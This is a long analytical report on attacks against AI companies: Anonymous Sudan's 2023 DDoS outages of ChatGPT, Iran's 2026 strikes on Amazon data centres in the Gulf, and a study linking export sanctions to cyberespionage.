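OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) gives most of these times, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* gives the time of the morning outage. The second incident stayed open for about 25 hours, but ChatGPT was not down the whole time. OpenAI told CNN that the incident had not compromised any user information (Kelly, *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*).

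Altman may have been partly right about demand. It takes less extra traffic to overload a busy service, so demand for the new features could have made the attack more effective.

OpenAI did not name an attacker, but Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram on 8 November. At that point, the evidence for its claim was no better than the evidence for the 313 Team's later claim about Bluesky. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that the group used its own server to attack OpenAI on 7 and 8 November and significantly disrupted ChatGPT.

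The FBI had searched that server. In a March 2024 *Affidavit*, FBI agent Elliott Peterson describes posing as a customer to buy access to the group's attack service and run test attacks. He later found those tests in the server's records, which showed that the records were accurate. Many attacks launched from the administrator's account also matched attacks the group had claimed on Telegram.

The evidence for a second attack, in December, is weaker. ChatGPT was intermittently unavailable for about 40 minutes, and Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility during the outage, according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT*. OpenAI didn't respond to Axios' questions about the claim. Prosecutors don't list this outage among the group's attacks, although they say their list is incomplete.

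### The reasons the group gave

The group said in its post of 8 November that it had attacked OpenAI because the company had explored investments in Israel, according to Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Hackers Claim Credit for OpenAI Outage* (2023). SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* adds that the hackers also objected to OpenAI being American and to its alleged bias against Palestinians.

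In December the group promised to keep attacking until ChatGPT stopped "having dehumanizing views of Palestinians" and OpenAI fired Tal Broda, its head of research platform, who had posted in support of Israel on social media. The campaign resembles the attack on Las Vegas Sands over Sheldon Adelson's remarks, except that few ChatGPT users would have heard of Broda.

It isn't clear whether Broda's posts had anything to do with the November attack. Peterson describes the demands for a dismissal and changes to the chatbot alongside that attack, but Axios quotes them from a December post. If the group first made these demands in December, it may have found Broda's posts while looking for another reason to attack a company it had already chosen.

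*Inside LameDuck* (2024), a report by Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks, connects the attack on OpenAI with a different grievance. When the group attacked Microsoft in June 2023, it said it would target American companies for as long as the United States interfered in Sudan. That was four months before the war in Gaza began, so the group already had a reason that could apply to OpenAI or any other American company.

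### Why analysts suspected Russia

When the group attacked OpenAI, SecurityWeek wrote that the group didn't appear to have ties to Sudan and seemed to be linked to Russian hackers. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* described the attack as "apparently tied to the Kremlin".

Analysts held this view partly because Anonymous Sudan had joined a pro-Russian campaign soon after it appeared in January 2023, posted partly in Russian and claimed an affiliation with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacktivist group. It also rented powerful servers, which some researchers thought too expensive for ordinary activists. Netscout argued that the group often ignored actions against Sudan or Islam in non-Western countries and mostly chose targets that suited the Kremlin. A spokesperson for the group had denied working for Russia.

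If a group attacks targets that suit Russia, that is weak evidence that it works for Russia, because an independent group hostile to the West would choose many of the same targets. Suppose 90% of Russian fronts and 60% of independent anti-Western groups would pick such targets. An analyst who considered the two equally likely at first should then put the chance of a Russian front at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, which is hardly enough to report a Russian attack on an AI company.

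Some of the group's targets were also consistent with how it described itself. In July 2023, months before Netscout published its argument, the group claimed responsibility for more than a week of attacks on Kenyan government services, banks, universities and hospitals. It said Kenya had questioned the sovereignty of Sudan's government.

### The two brothers

Prosecutors charged two brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27, alleging that Ahmed ran the attack servers and posted many of the claims, and that Alaa wrote code the servers used to communicate. Peterson interviewed both brothers in March 2024. Ahmed admitted helping to run Anonymous Sudan and its attack service. He also admitted being "WilfordCEO", the seller from whom the FBI had bought access.

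During the interview with Ahmed's brother, the group announced on Telegram that it had begun an attack on the United Arab Emirates. Peterson asked the brother to contact Ahmed. The brother then said that he had asked Ahmed to stop and that the attack was over, and the announcement disappeared. Peterson had not confirmed that the attack took place, but Ahmed appears to have deleted the announcement, which suggests that he controlled the group's Telegram channel.

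Besides the brothers, the indictment describes three members whom it does not charge. One helped Ahmed run the attacks, one developed an attack tool and one acted as spokesperson. The grand jury knew who the first two were, but the indictment does not state whether the jurors knew who the spokesperson was.

Authorities arrested the brothers abroad in March 2024 and still held them that October, according to CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*. The American prosecutor wouldn't name the country or discuss extradition. The charges are allegations, but Ahmed's admission and the server records are much stronger evidence than the analysts had in 2023.

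Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) reports that officials told The Washington Post they didn't believe any government had financed or supported the group. Peterson found that people based in Sudan led it, though it sometimes seemed to act together with Killnet. Cloudflare thinks the charges don't rule out some Russian involvement, partly because the group also attacked Ukrainian state organisations and transport in the Baltic countries. Those attacks would fit cooperation with Russian hacktivists and direction by the Russian state equally well.

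The November 2023 attack therefore should not count as a Russian state attack on an AI company. Lists of such attacks compiled in the eleven months before the charges could easily have included it, and work that relies on them may still repeat the error. The case shows that a few people with rented servers could disrupt ChatGPT, but it gives no evidence about whether Russia would attack an AI developer in a crisis.

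It was reasonable to suspect that the group was a front for a state, since NoName057(16) and Handala both turned out to have state backing. But it was a mistake to treat that suspicion as fact before anyone had evidence from the group's servers or members.

### An attack service for sale

Anonymous Sudan sold access to the same system it used for its own attacks. A customer logged in to a central server and chose a target. The central server then sent commands to rented cloud servers, which sent traffic to the victim through other people's badly configured machines. The victim saw those machines' addresses instead of the rented servers' addresses.

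Like NoName057(16), the group aimed at the parts of a service that are easiest to overload. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, says the group found vulnerable API endpoints, where a service accepts requests from other software. Overloading one of these could make the whole service unusable. The group also knew ways around some companies' DDoS protection.

In about a year, users of the system launched more than 35,000 attacks. That total includes attacks by paying customers, so it overstates what Anonymous Sudan did itself. Peterson found more than 100 users, including the administrators.

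On 11 November 2023, three days after the main ChatGPT outages, the group offered access for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 for 30 days. The FBI's undercover purchase cost $600. If 100 customers had each bought a 30-day subscription, the group would have earned $170,000.

A state could hide its part in an attack by hiring such a service, because the victim would see the same traffic whoever paid. But the indictment attributes the November attack on OpenAI to members of the group and mentions no customer who ordered it.

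### Belief, publicity and money

People who studied the case disagree about the group's main motive. Martin Estrada, the American prosecutor in charge, told The Washington Post that the motive was mainly ideological, "with financial sprinkled in". CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wanted notoriety. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the FBI regarded the high-profile attacks as advertising for the group's paid service.

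The best evidence of belief comes from attacks on Israel. In May 2023 Ahmed privately offered to pay someone for help attacking an Israeli rocket-warning service. This offer is more convincing than a public slogan because it brought no publicity. On 7 October, the day of the Hamas attack, Ahmed looked at the website of one such service at about 4:11 UTC, and the group began attacking the service three minutes later.

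The group attacked OpenAI a month after the war began, during a series of attacks on well-known American organisations. Between 27 October and 9 November it attacked CNN, The Washington Post, the Associated Press, Yahoo, PayPal, the retailer Target, OpenAI and Cloudflare. It had accused Western news organisations of spreading propaganda about the war, but Target had no obvious part in that propaganda.

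Similar attacks had begun before the war. In September 2023 the group attacked Google, the games platform Steam, and the streaming services Hulu and Netflix. It said it attacked Netflix for showing LGBT content. In January 2024 it attacked a website belonging to xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Prosecutors give no reason for the xAI attack. Google also develops frontier AI, but nothing in the indictment suggests that the group attacked it for that reason.

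The group was keen to get credit. In June 2023 it was furious when Microsoft described an outage as a technical problem. On 8 November it told OpenAI that it would force the company, too, to admit it had suffered a DDoS attack. After an outage in Chad in January 2024, a member posed as a journalist and asked a company that monitors internet access to report that Anonymous Sudan had caused the outage. In March the group posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage, which Peterson heard was caused by an internal fault.

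Money clearly mattered in other attacks. The group demanded $1 million from Microsoft and, according to Cloudflare, $30,000 from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. Its demands to Scandinavian Airlines rose from $3,500 to $3 million. Prosecutors list no demand for money from OpenAI, but about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week, so attacking it could still attract customers for the group.

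The attack on Cloudflare had a similar mixture of motives. The group said it attacked the company because it was American and protected Israeli websites. Three days later, the group offered to sell a way around Cloudflare's protection for $5,000. But it had been advertising its attack service since February 2023, so the timing of the November offers doesn't prove that it attacked either company to find customers.

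Publicity is probably the best explanation for the group's choice of OpenAI. Its members seem to have cared about the war, but they were already attacking well-known American companies and could find a reason for each attack. The war may have made an attack on OpenAI more likely or brought it forward, but without the war the group might well have attacked ChatGPT anyway and given Sudan as the reason.

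### The claim of 22 May 2026

There is no good evidence for a similar claim from 2026. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Cyberattack*, a brief summary of another site's article, reports that the IRGC group CyberAv3ngers claimed to have disrupted OpenAI on 22 May, ten days after the Spotify outage. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates on ChatGPT paid plans* (2026) and *Elevated latency and error rates for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking* (2026) reproduce OpenAI's status notices for two incidents on 21 May, which mention no attack. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one incident open for 33% of the hours in May, so an invented claim could easily have coincided with a real fault.

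## Iran's strikes on data centres and the military use of AI

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The strikes put parts of Amazon's cloud out of service for months, whereas Anonymous Sudan interrupted ChatGPT for hours. AWS runs websites and software for other organisations, and its customers include the US military. It also runs Claude, the Anthropic model that the military reportedly used to help choose targets in Iran.

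Iran has repeatedly cited military use as its reason for attacking Amazon's data centres, so these strikes are the main evidence on whether such use makes AI companies targets. They are good evidence that Iran treats cloud and AI companies as part of the American war effort, but much weaker evidence that a company's own military work decides whether Iran attacks it, because the data centres were also large, undefended and close to Iran.

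### The damage on 1 March

*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that drones "directly struck" two data centres in the UAE and that another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which lie within 100 kilometres of each other and have separate power, cooling and network connections so that if one fails the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one.

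Separate zones work well against accidents. Suppose each zone breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three are down on a given day is then about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or three in a million. An attacker who sends drones to several sites on the same morning makes the failures happen together, so the calculation no longer applies.

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon first blamed connectivity and power problems, then confirmed the drone strikes, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services in the region.

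Many businesses in the Gulf relied on the data centres. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and three large UAE banks all reported problems. EnterpriseAM, a news service whose own website had gone down, found that several of these companies soon recovered by moving to AWS data centres on other continents, but the app and contact centre of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank were still down at that point.

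Amazon's own recovery has taken far longer. On 30 April it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected the work to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was also still offline. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date. Iran had attacked Bahrain again by then, so the first strike did not cause all of that delay.

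### Whether Iran aimed at all three sites

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify what part such data centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Fars's explanation fits the damage poorly. It doesn't account for the two direct hits in the UAE, and Bahrain is the only one of the three sites where, according to Amazon, no drone hit the building. The drone in Bahrain may have missed, or it may have been aimed at something else and Iran claimed the damage afterwards, much as hacktivists claim outages they didn't cause.

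Iran was attacking many other places at the time, including airports, hotels and oil and gas facilities. In the first month of the war it launched more than 3,000 drones and missiles at four Gulf countries, according to figures from the think tank CSIS reported by Quartz. Some were bound to hit commercial buildings by accident. The Record also reports that debris started fires at the data centres, possibly because air defences had shot down a drone nearby. An early Tom's Hardware report, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, did not confirm that Iran had aimed at Amazon.

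Iran probably aimed at least at the two Amazon sites it hit in the UAE. Those hits and the damage to a third Amazon site in Bahrain came on the same morning, which is unlikely to have been an accident. Iran's later attacks on Amazon make it more likely that it chose the UAE sites deliberately.

The strikes probably did little to the US military's computing. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government work runs in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. Kahn writes that outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected military computing. The IRGC may not have known what the buildings held. The wording of Fars's statement, about identifying the data centres' role, suggests that Iran wanted to publicise their military connection as much as to break it.

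### The threats from March to November

The table separates Iran's threats and claims from what others confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Threat or attack | Condition or reason Iran gave | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones damage three AWS sites | The Bahrain site's role in supporting the enemy | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| About 11 March | A news agency linked to the IRGC lists six companies | Military use of their technology | — |
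| 31 March | The IRGC names 18 companies | One site for every assassination, from 1 April | — |
| 1 April | Iran strikes a site in Bahrain | Support for the enemy's military and intelligence work | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company's facility |
| 2 April | Iran claims to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai | — | Dubai denied it |
| 3 April | An IRGC video threatens OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi | If the US bombs power and desalination plants | No strike by 6 April |
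| 18–24 July | Iran strikes two sites in Bahrain that host AWS | An American strike on a nuclear plant; help for US military intelligence | Satellite images show damage at both |
| 30 November | Iran's security chief threatens US-linked data centres | If the US orders new strikes | — |

The first list, published by the IRGC-linked news agency Tasnim, named Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. Politis' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards List Major US Tech Firms as 'Legitimate Targets'* quotes a warning that Iran's "legitimate targets" would expand as the war spread to infrastructure, but no deadline or act that would trigger an attack. A threat this vague is hard to test, because Iran could present almost any later strike as carrying it out.

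Iran also published the locations of potential targets. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a CSIS finding from March that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Breached.Company, a less reliable source, describes a list of 30 sites, including Amazon offices, that Tasnim published in mid-March. It also reports that drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again on 24 March, but the disruption doesn't establish that Iran was aiming at AWS that day.

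The threat of 31 March was much more specific. The IRGC said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, it would destroy a listed company's facility "for every assassination in Iran". It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre of them to evacuate, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Intel said it was taking steps to protect its staff and facilities in the region.

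On 1 April, Iran struck a site in Bahrain. MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026) reports that the interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility without naming the company, and that the Financial Times identified it as AWS, citing a single source. Breached.Company places the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that housed AWS equipment. Both accounts could be right, because the AWS site may have been inside Batelco's headquarters.

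The strike on Amazon's facility in Bahrain looks more like a continuation of the attacks on Amazon than the start of the IRGC's threatened attacks on 18 companies, although its timing matched the threat. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* is mistaken in counting Amazon among the companies threatened the day before, since bne IntelliNews names all 18 and Amazon isn't one of them. The IRGC had also made its threat conditional on a new assassination, but it justified the strike by citing the data centres' support for enemy operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

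Iran said on 2 April that it had struck Oracle's data centre in Dubai, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day. Both had a reason to mislead, because Iran wanted its threats to look credible and Dubai wanted to reassure investors. Oracle was on the list of companies Iran had threatened, so a confirmed strike would be the clearest case of Iran carrying out a threat.

### The video about OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi

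The 3 April video threatened "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners. The video cut from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-time footage of the site. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not commented publicly. The first part of the site was not due to open until the end of 2026, so a strike in April would have destroyed a data centre still under construction.

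Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC said Iran would attack Stargate if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. A ceasefire began within days, and the United States had apparently not bombed the plants. The fact that Iran didn't attack Stargate in April therefore doesn't show that it was bluffing.

The United States came closer to meeting the condition in July, when it struck the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Iran retaliated against Amazon in Bahrain but apparently did not attack Stargate. Darkhovin was still under construction and supplied no electricity, so the IRGC may not have thought the April threat applied. It may also have wanted to avoid a larger confrontation with the UAE.

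The war has still changed the project. Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt AI campus that was to include Stargate (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area. The strikes on Amazon probably influenced this decision at least as much as the video did, because they showed that Iran could hit data centres in the UAE.

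### The return to Bahrain in July

The ceasefire collapsed after 7 July, when Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Iran then struck a site in the town of Askar on 18 and 21 July and another in Zallaq on 24 July, according to Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a non-profit that records attacks. ICT Business reports that Batelco runs the Askar site.

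The first Iranian claims were hard to check. The IRGC said several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* reported on 21 July that Bahrain had intercepted Iranian attacks but would not say what they had targeted or damaged. AWS's status page listed the region as unavailable, but this did not confirm the claim because, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) pointed out, the region had already been offline for months.

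Better evidence came a week later, when Bloomberg compared detailed satellite images of the damage that the IRGC had released with independent images from the European Space Agency. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, the agency's images showed damage at both sites at about the right time but were too coarse to show how much. No one checked the 313 Team's claims about Spotify and Truth Social in this way.

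The July strikes were almost certainly deliberate. Iran named Amazon as the target, hit the same site twice and then attacked another in a different town. These strikes are therefore much stronger evidence of intent than those of 1 March.

The IRGC said the missiles were retaliation for Darkhovin and that the data centre had played an important part in gathering intelligence for the US military, according to a statement published on 24 July by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The two reasons are compatible, because Darkhovin could explain why Iran attacked that week and the military connection could explain why it chose Amazon.

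The strikes had little practical effect on Amazon's services because its customers had already moved elsewhere. If Iran had mainly wanted to disrupt American military computing, it would have gained more by hitting a working data centre. Hitting an offline site makes more sense as punishment, publicity or a way to delay repairs.

### Military use of Claude and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

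The military uses of AI that might have provoked Iran are fairly well documented. Kahn cites several news organisations that reported that the US military used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

Claude works inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for targeting and logistics. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Washington Post report that the system helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In military exercises, Maven cut targeting time from 12 hours to less than a minute and let 20 people do work that had required 2,000. These figures are for the whole system and don't measure Claude's contribution. Human analysts check the output in life-and-death situations.

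Before the war, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use and decided to ban Claude from defence work. American forces still used it in Iran, presumably because software built into a targeting system is hard to remove just as a war begins.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department after the dispute, and many of its users objected. Uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app reportedly rose 295% from the day before on 28 February, the day the war began, according to Security Boulevard's *Pro-Iranian Hacktivists Join Nation-State Groups in Targeting U.S., Israel, Others*. Anyone in Tehran who followed American technology news in March would have known that both companies had dealings with the department.

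Iran's complaints about AI were more general. On 31 March the IRGC said that American information technology and AI companies were "the main element in designing and tracking terror targets". It accused the 18 companies of playing a part in killing Iranian leaders, including Khamenei. The passages that bne IntelliNews and Quartz quote don't name Claude or mention OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. In July, Iran said it was attacking Amazon for supporting the US military's use of AI on its platform, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). That could refer to Claude or any other model the military runs there.

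Iranian officials may have mentioned Claude elsewhere, but Iran's best-known threats don't depend on the details of the Pentagon disputes. The video about OpenAI's site, for example, tied the attack to Trump's threats against power plants, not to any military work OpenAI had agreed to do.

### Why the IRGC named these 18 companies

The 31 March list included all six companies from the first list. The IRGC added Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco, HP, Dell, Tesla, Boeing, GE, the bank JPMorgan Chase and two companies from the UAE, G42 and the cybersecurity firm Spire Solutions. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

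Military contracts could explain some of these names. Palantir supplied the targeting system and Boeing makes military aircraft. Tasnim also gave military use as its reason for listing the first six, though it gave no details of specific operations. It is harder to explain why a bank and a carmaker are on a list of companies said to find people to kill, and harder still to explain the omissions. If companies had been listed for their military work, Anthropic should have been near the top, because its model was part of the system that helped choose the targets. OpenAI should have been there too, because of its recent agreement with the Pentagon.

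The companies' presence within missile range explains more. Quartz understood the threat to cover their sites in the Middle East, not those in the United States. This would explain the inclusion of G42 and Spire Solutions, which are neither American nor especially famous but are based within reach of Iran's missiles. It could also explain Anthropic's absence, since an attacker looking for the computers that run Claude in the Gulf would have found Amazon's buildings. OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi was still under construction.

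Fame could explain why the list includes Apple, Google and Tesla, but not why it leaves out OpenAI. A threat to a well-known company gets more attention, and the 313 Team seems to have chosen Spotify for much the same reason. But the list also includes Cisco, Dell and even Spire Solutions, which most people would recognise less readily than ChatGPT.

None of these explanations accounts for Amazon's absence from the list, as it had military customers, sites in range and a famous name. The IRGC may have seen no need to threaten a company it was already attacking, or it may have compiled the list carelessly. The list was a poor guide to what Iran would hit. Up to the end of July, the confirmed attacks on data centres were on sites linked to Amazon, and the only reported attack on a data centre of a company on the list was the disputed strike on Oracle.

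OpenAI's absence from the list is also weak evidence that Iran wasn't interested in the company, because the list included four of its partners on the Abu Dhabi site. G42 was building the site, Oracle was due to help run it, Nvidia was supplying the chips and Cisco the network. Three days later the IRGC threatened the site itself.

The IRGC most likely began with companies it associated with the military, then added well-known companies and those with offices nearby. Location probably mattered most, because it limited what Iran could attack.

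Data centres are also easy to damage. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, describes them as "large, relatively fragile" and notes that they have no air defences of their own. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a data centre offline. An analyst quoted by Reuters asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

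Location and fragility don't fully explain why Iran kept targeting Amazon, though. The Gulf states had about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, much of it presumably belonging to other companies. Iran cited Amazon's military work, but Microsoft, Google and Oracle were on both lists for the military use of their technology, so this doesn't explain why Iran chose Amazon over them. Perhaps Amazon's sites were the easiest to identify or reach. Iran may also have targeted Bahrain again because it had already publicly called Amazon's data centres there military targets.

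### Whether refusing military work would protect a company

Anthropic had set limits on military work but had not refused it all, and American forces were using Claude to help choose targets. So although the company had quarrelled with the Pentagon and was missing from both lists, its case does not test whether refusing military work protects a company. If Iran had been selecting companies by their part in the war, the dispute would have given it little reason to spare Anthropic.

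A useful comparison would be a large American company with data centres in the Gulf and no military customers. If Iran left that company alone while attacking others nearby, its refusal to serve the military might have helped. Without such a case, nobody can separate the effect of refusing from the effects of distance or luck.

A company that refuses military work can also suffer when Iran attacks one that accepts it. Careem and the UAE's banks lost service on 1 March because they used the same cloud as the US military. An AI developer that rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google would be exposed in the same way, because it can't choose its cloud provider's other customers.

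Iran's most recent threats may make refusing military work even less useful. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports him saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" and that no American family's investments would escape. Express News, a Pakistani outlet, had reported a similar threat in October. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen, 2026) notes that Iran has also claimed it could cause an economic crisis worse than the Great Depression. An attacker with this aim would choose the sites where Americans have invested the most money, regardless of their military use.

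Refusing military work could still help somewhat. Military use was the stated reason for the first list and for the attacks on Amazon, so a company with no such work would give Iran one less justification. It would also hold less information about the war for spies to steal. Russian hackers went after logistics companies for information about aid shipments, and an AI company that handles military data could attract spies for a similar reason.

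Keeping computers and copies of data out of range is a more reliable defence against missiles. The Amazon customers who recovered after March mostly did so in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Distance doesn't protect against hackers, who can attack a company in California as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. The missile strikes are therefore a limited guide to which AI companies Iranian hackers would choose.

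## Export controls and fear of a rival's lead: would they draw attacks on AI developers?

Iran struck Amazon's data centres during a war that was not about AI. States could also attack AI developers because of AI itself. A state that can't buy advanced chips or use the best models might try to steal a model, and one that feared a rival was about to build a far more powerful AI might try to sabotage the project.

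There is some statistical evidence that countries under export sanctions spy more on the countries that impose them. But Russia, Iran and North Korea can download or rent models nearly as good as the ones they would have to steal. The argument that fear of a rival's lead would drive a country to sabotage AI developers is mostly theoretical, and it fits China better than any of these three.

### Export sanctions and espionage from 2001 to 2020

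*An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) compares pairs of countries in each year from 2001 to 2020. It treats each direction separately, so Iranian spying on the United States and American spying on Iran are different cases. Its standard model has 711,044 cases, nearly all with no known spying. The incidents come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, which lists cyber operations between states, and the sanctions come from the Global Sanctions Database.

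Spying and sanctions may each cause the other, so a simple comparison could mislead. To address this, Yoo and Lee worked in two stages. They first estimated how likely one country was to impose export sanctions on the other, using the previous year's sanctions, the two countries' votes at the UN, their trade and how democratic they were. The difference between this estimate and what happened, called the residual, reflects whatever else led to the sanctions. They then estimated the number of espionage incidents from the sanctions and the residual, along with earlier espionage, hacking ability, rivalry, armed conflict and several other factors.

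The second stage has the form

expected incidents = exp(0.927 × S + other terms),

where S is 1 if the spying country is under export sanctions from the other country and 0 if it isn't. Sanctions therefore multiply the expected number of incidents by e^0.927, or 2.53. The standard error is 0.383, so the 95% interval is

e^(0.927 ± 1.96 × 0.383),

or about 1.2 to 5.4. Suppose a country would otherwise carry out 0.2 known incidents a year against another, or one every five years. Under sanctions the model would expect 0.51 a year, or about one every two years. With the ends of the interval, the figure could be as low as 0.24 or as high as 1.07.

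Yoo and Lee ran five other versions of the model, including one without the residual, one limited to politically relevant pairs of countries, and one that used a different database of incidents. The estimates ranged from 1.96 to 2.87 times as many incidents, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of data or method.

The same model also gives estimates for rivalry and war.

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplies expected incidents by | 95% interval |
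|---|---|---|---|
| Export sanctions | 0.927 (0.383) | 2.53 | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| Armed conflict between the two | 1.718 (0.932) | 5.6 | 0.9 to 35 |
| Strategic rivalry | 4.937 (0.452) | 139 | 57 to 338 |

The interval for armed conflict is so wide that it includes the possibility of no effect, probably because few pairs of countries fought each other in those years. The effect of armed conflict was larger and clearer among politically relevant pairs.

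### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Rivalry matters far more than sanctions in this model, and governments mostly impose sanctions on their rivals. Yoo and Lee control for rivalry, but they record it only as yes or no. If the most hostile rivals are also the most likely to sanction and spy on each other, some of the effect of hostility will look like an effect of sanctions.

The two-stage method doesn't fully solve this problem. It assumes that UN votes, trade and the previous year's sanctions affect spying only by making sanctions more or less likely. But countries that always vote against each other at the UN probably have other reasons to spy on each other. The model also relies heavily on comparing different pairs of countries, instead of following each pair before and after sanctions. A lasting difference between two pairs could therefore look like an effect of sanctions.

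Yoo and Lee acknowledge that many victims never disclose espionage. Sanctioning countries may also detect and report a larger share of it than other countries do, because the United States and its allies impose many of the world's sanctions and have many of the security companies that look for Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers. If sanctioning countries detected twice as large a share of the spying as others, the real increase would be about 1.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

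The case studies are less convincing than the statistics. Yoo and Lee find that North Korea's theft of technology rose sharply from 2013, when a UN resolution tightened controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. That year Kim Jong-un called for the country to "break through the blockade", and by 2016 its hackers had taken blueprints of the F-15 fighter. Yoo and Lee also link US export controls tightened in 2007 to Chinese hackers' theft of American technology from 2008 onward. But governments have changed export controls so often that almost any theft follows some tightening. Export controls also don't explain why Chinese spying on the United States fell in 2016, after the two countries' presidents had agreed not to support the theft of intellectual property.

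The Dutch findings about Laundry Bear fit Yoo and Lee's result, but they can't separate the effect of sanctions from that of rivalry either.

Yoo and Lee's result probably reflects some real effect of sanctions, but 2.53 is more likely to be too high than too low. The result is also hard to apply to AI. The main data end in 2020, before the United States began its broad controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022. Russia, Iran and North Korea were already under American export sanctions by then, so S was already 1 for all three. The model compares countries under sanctions with countries that aren't, so it can't measure the effect of adding a rule about AI to long-standing sanctions.

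### American controls on chips and models

The newest American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries. One group is countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The change makes little difference for Russia, Iran and North Korea, because wider American embargoes and sanctions already made such a licence very unlikely.

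The rule also covers chips that a company uses without owning them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips, although other sanctions would still make it hard for Russian, Iranian and North Korean customers to rent them legally.

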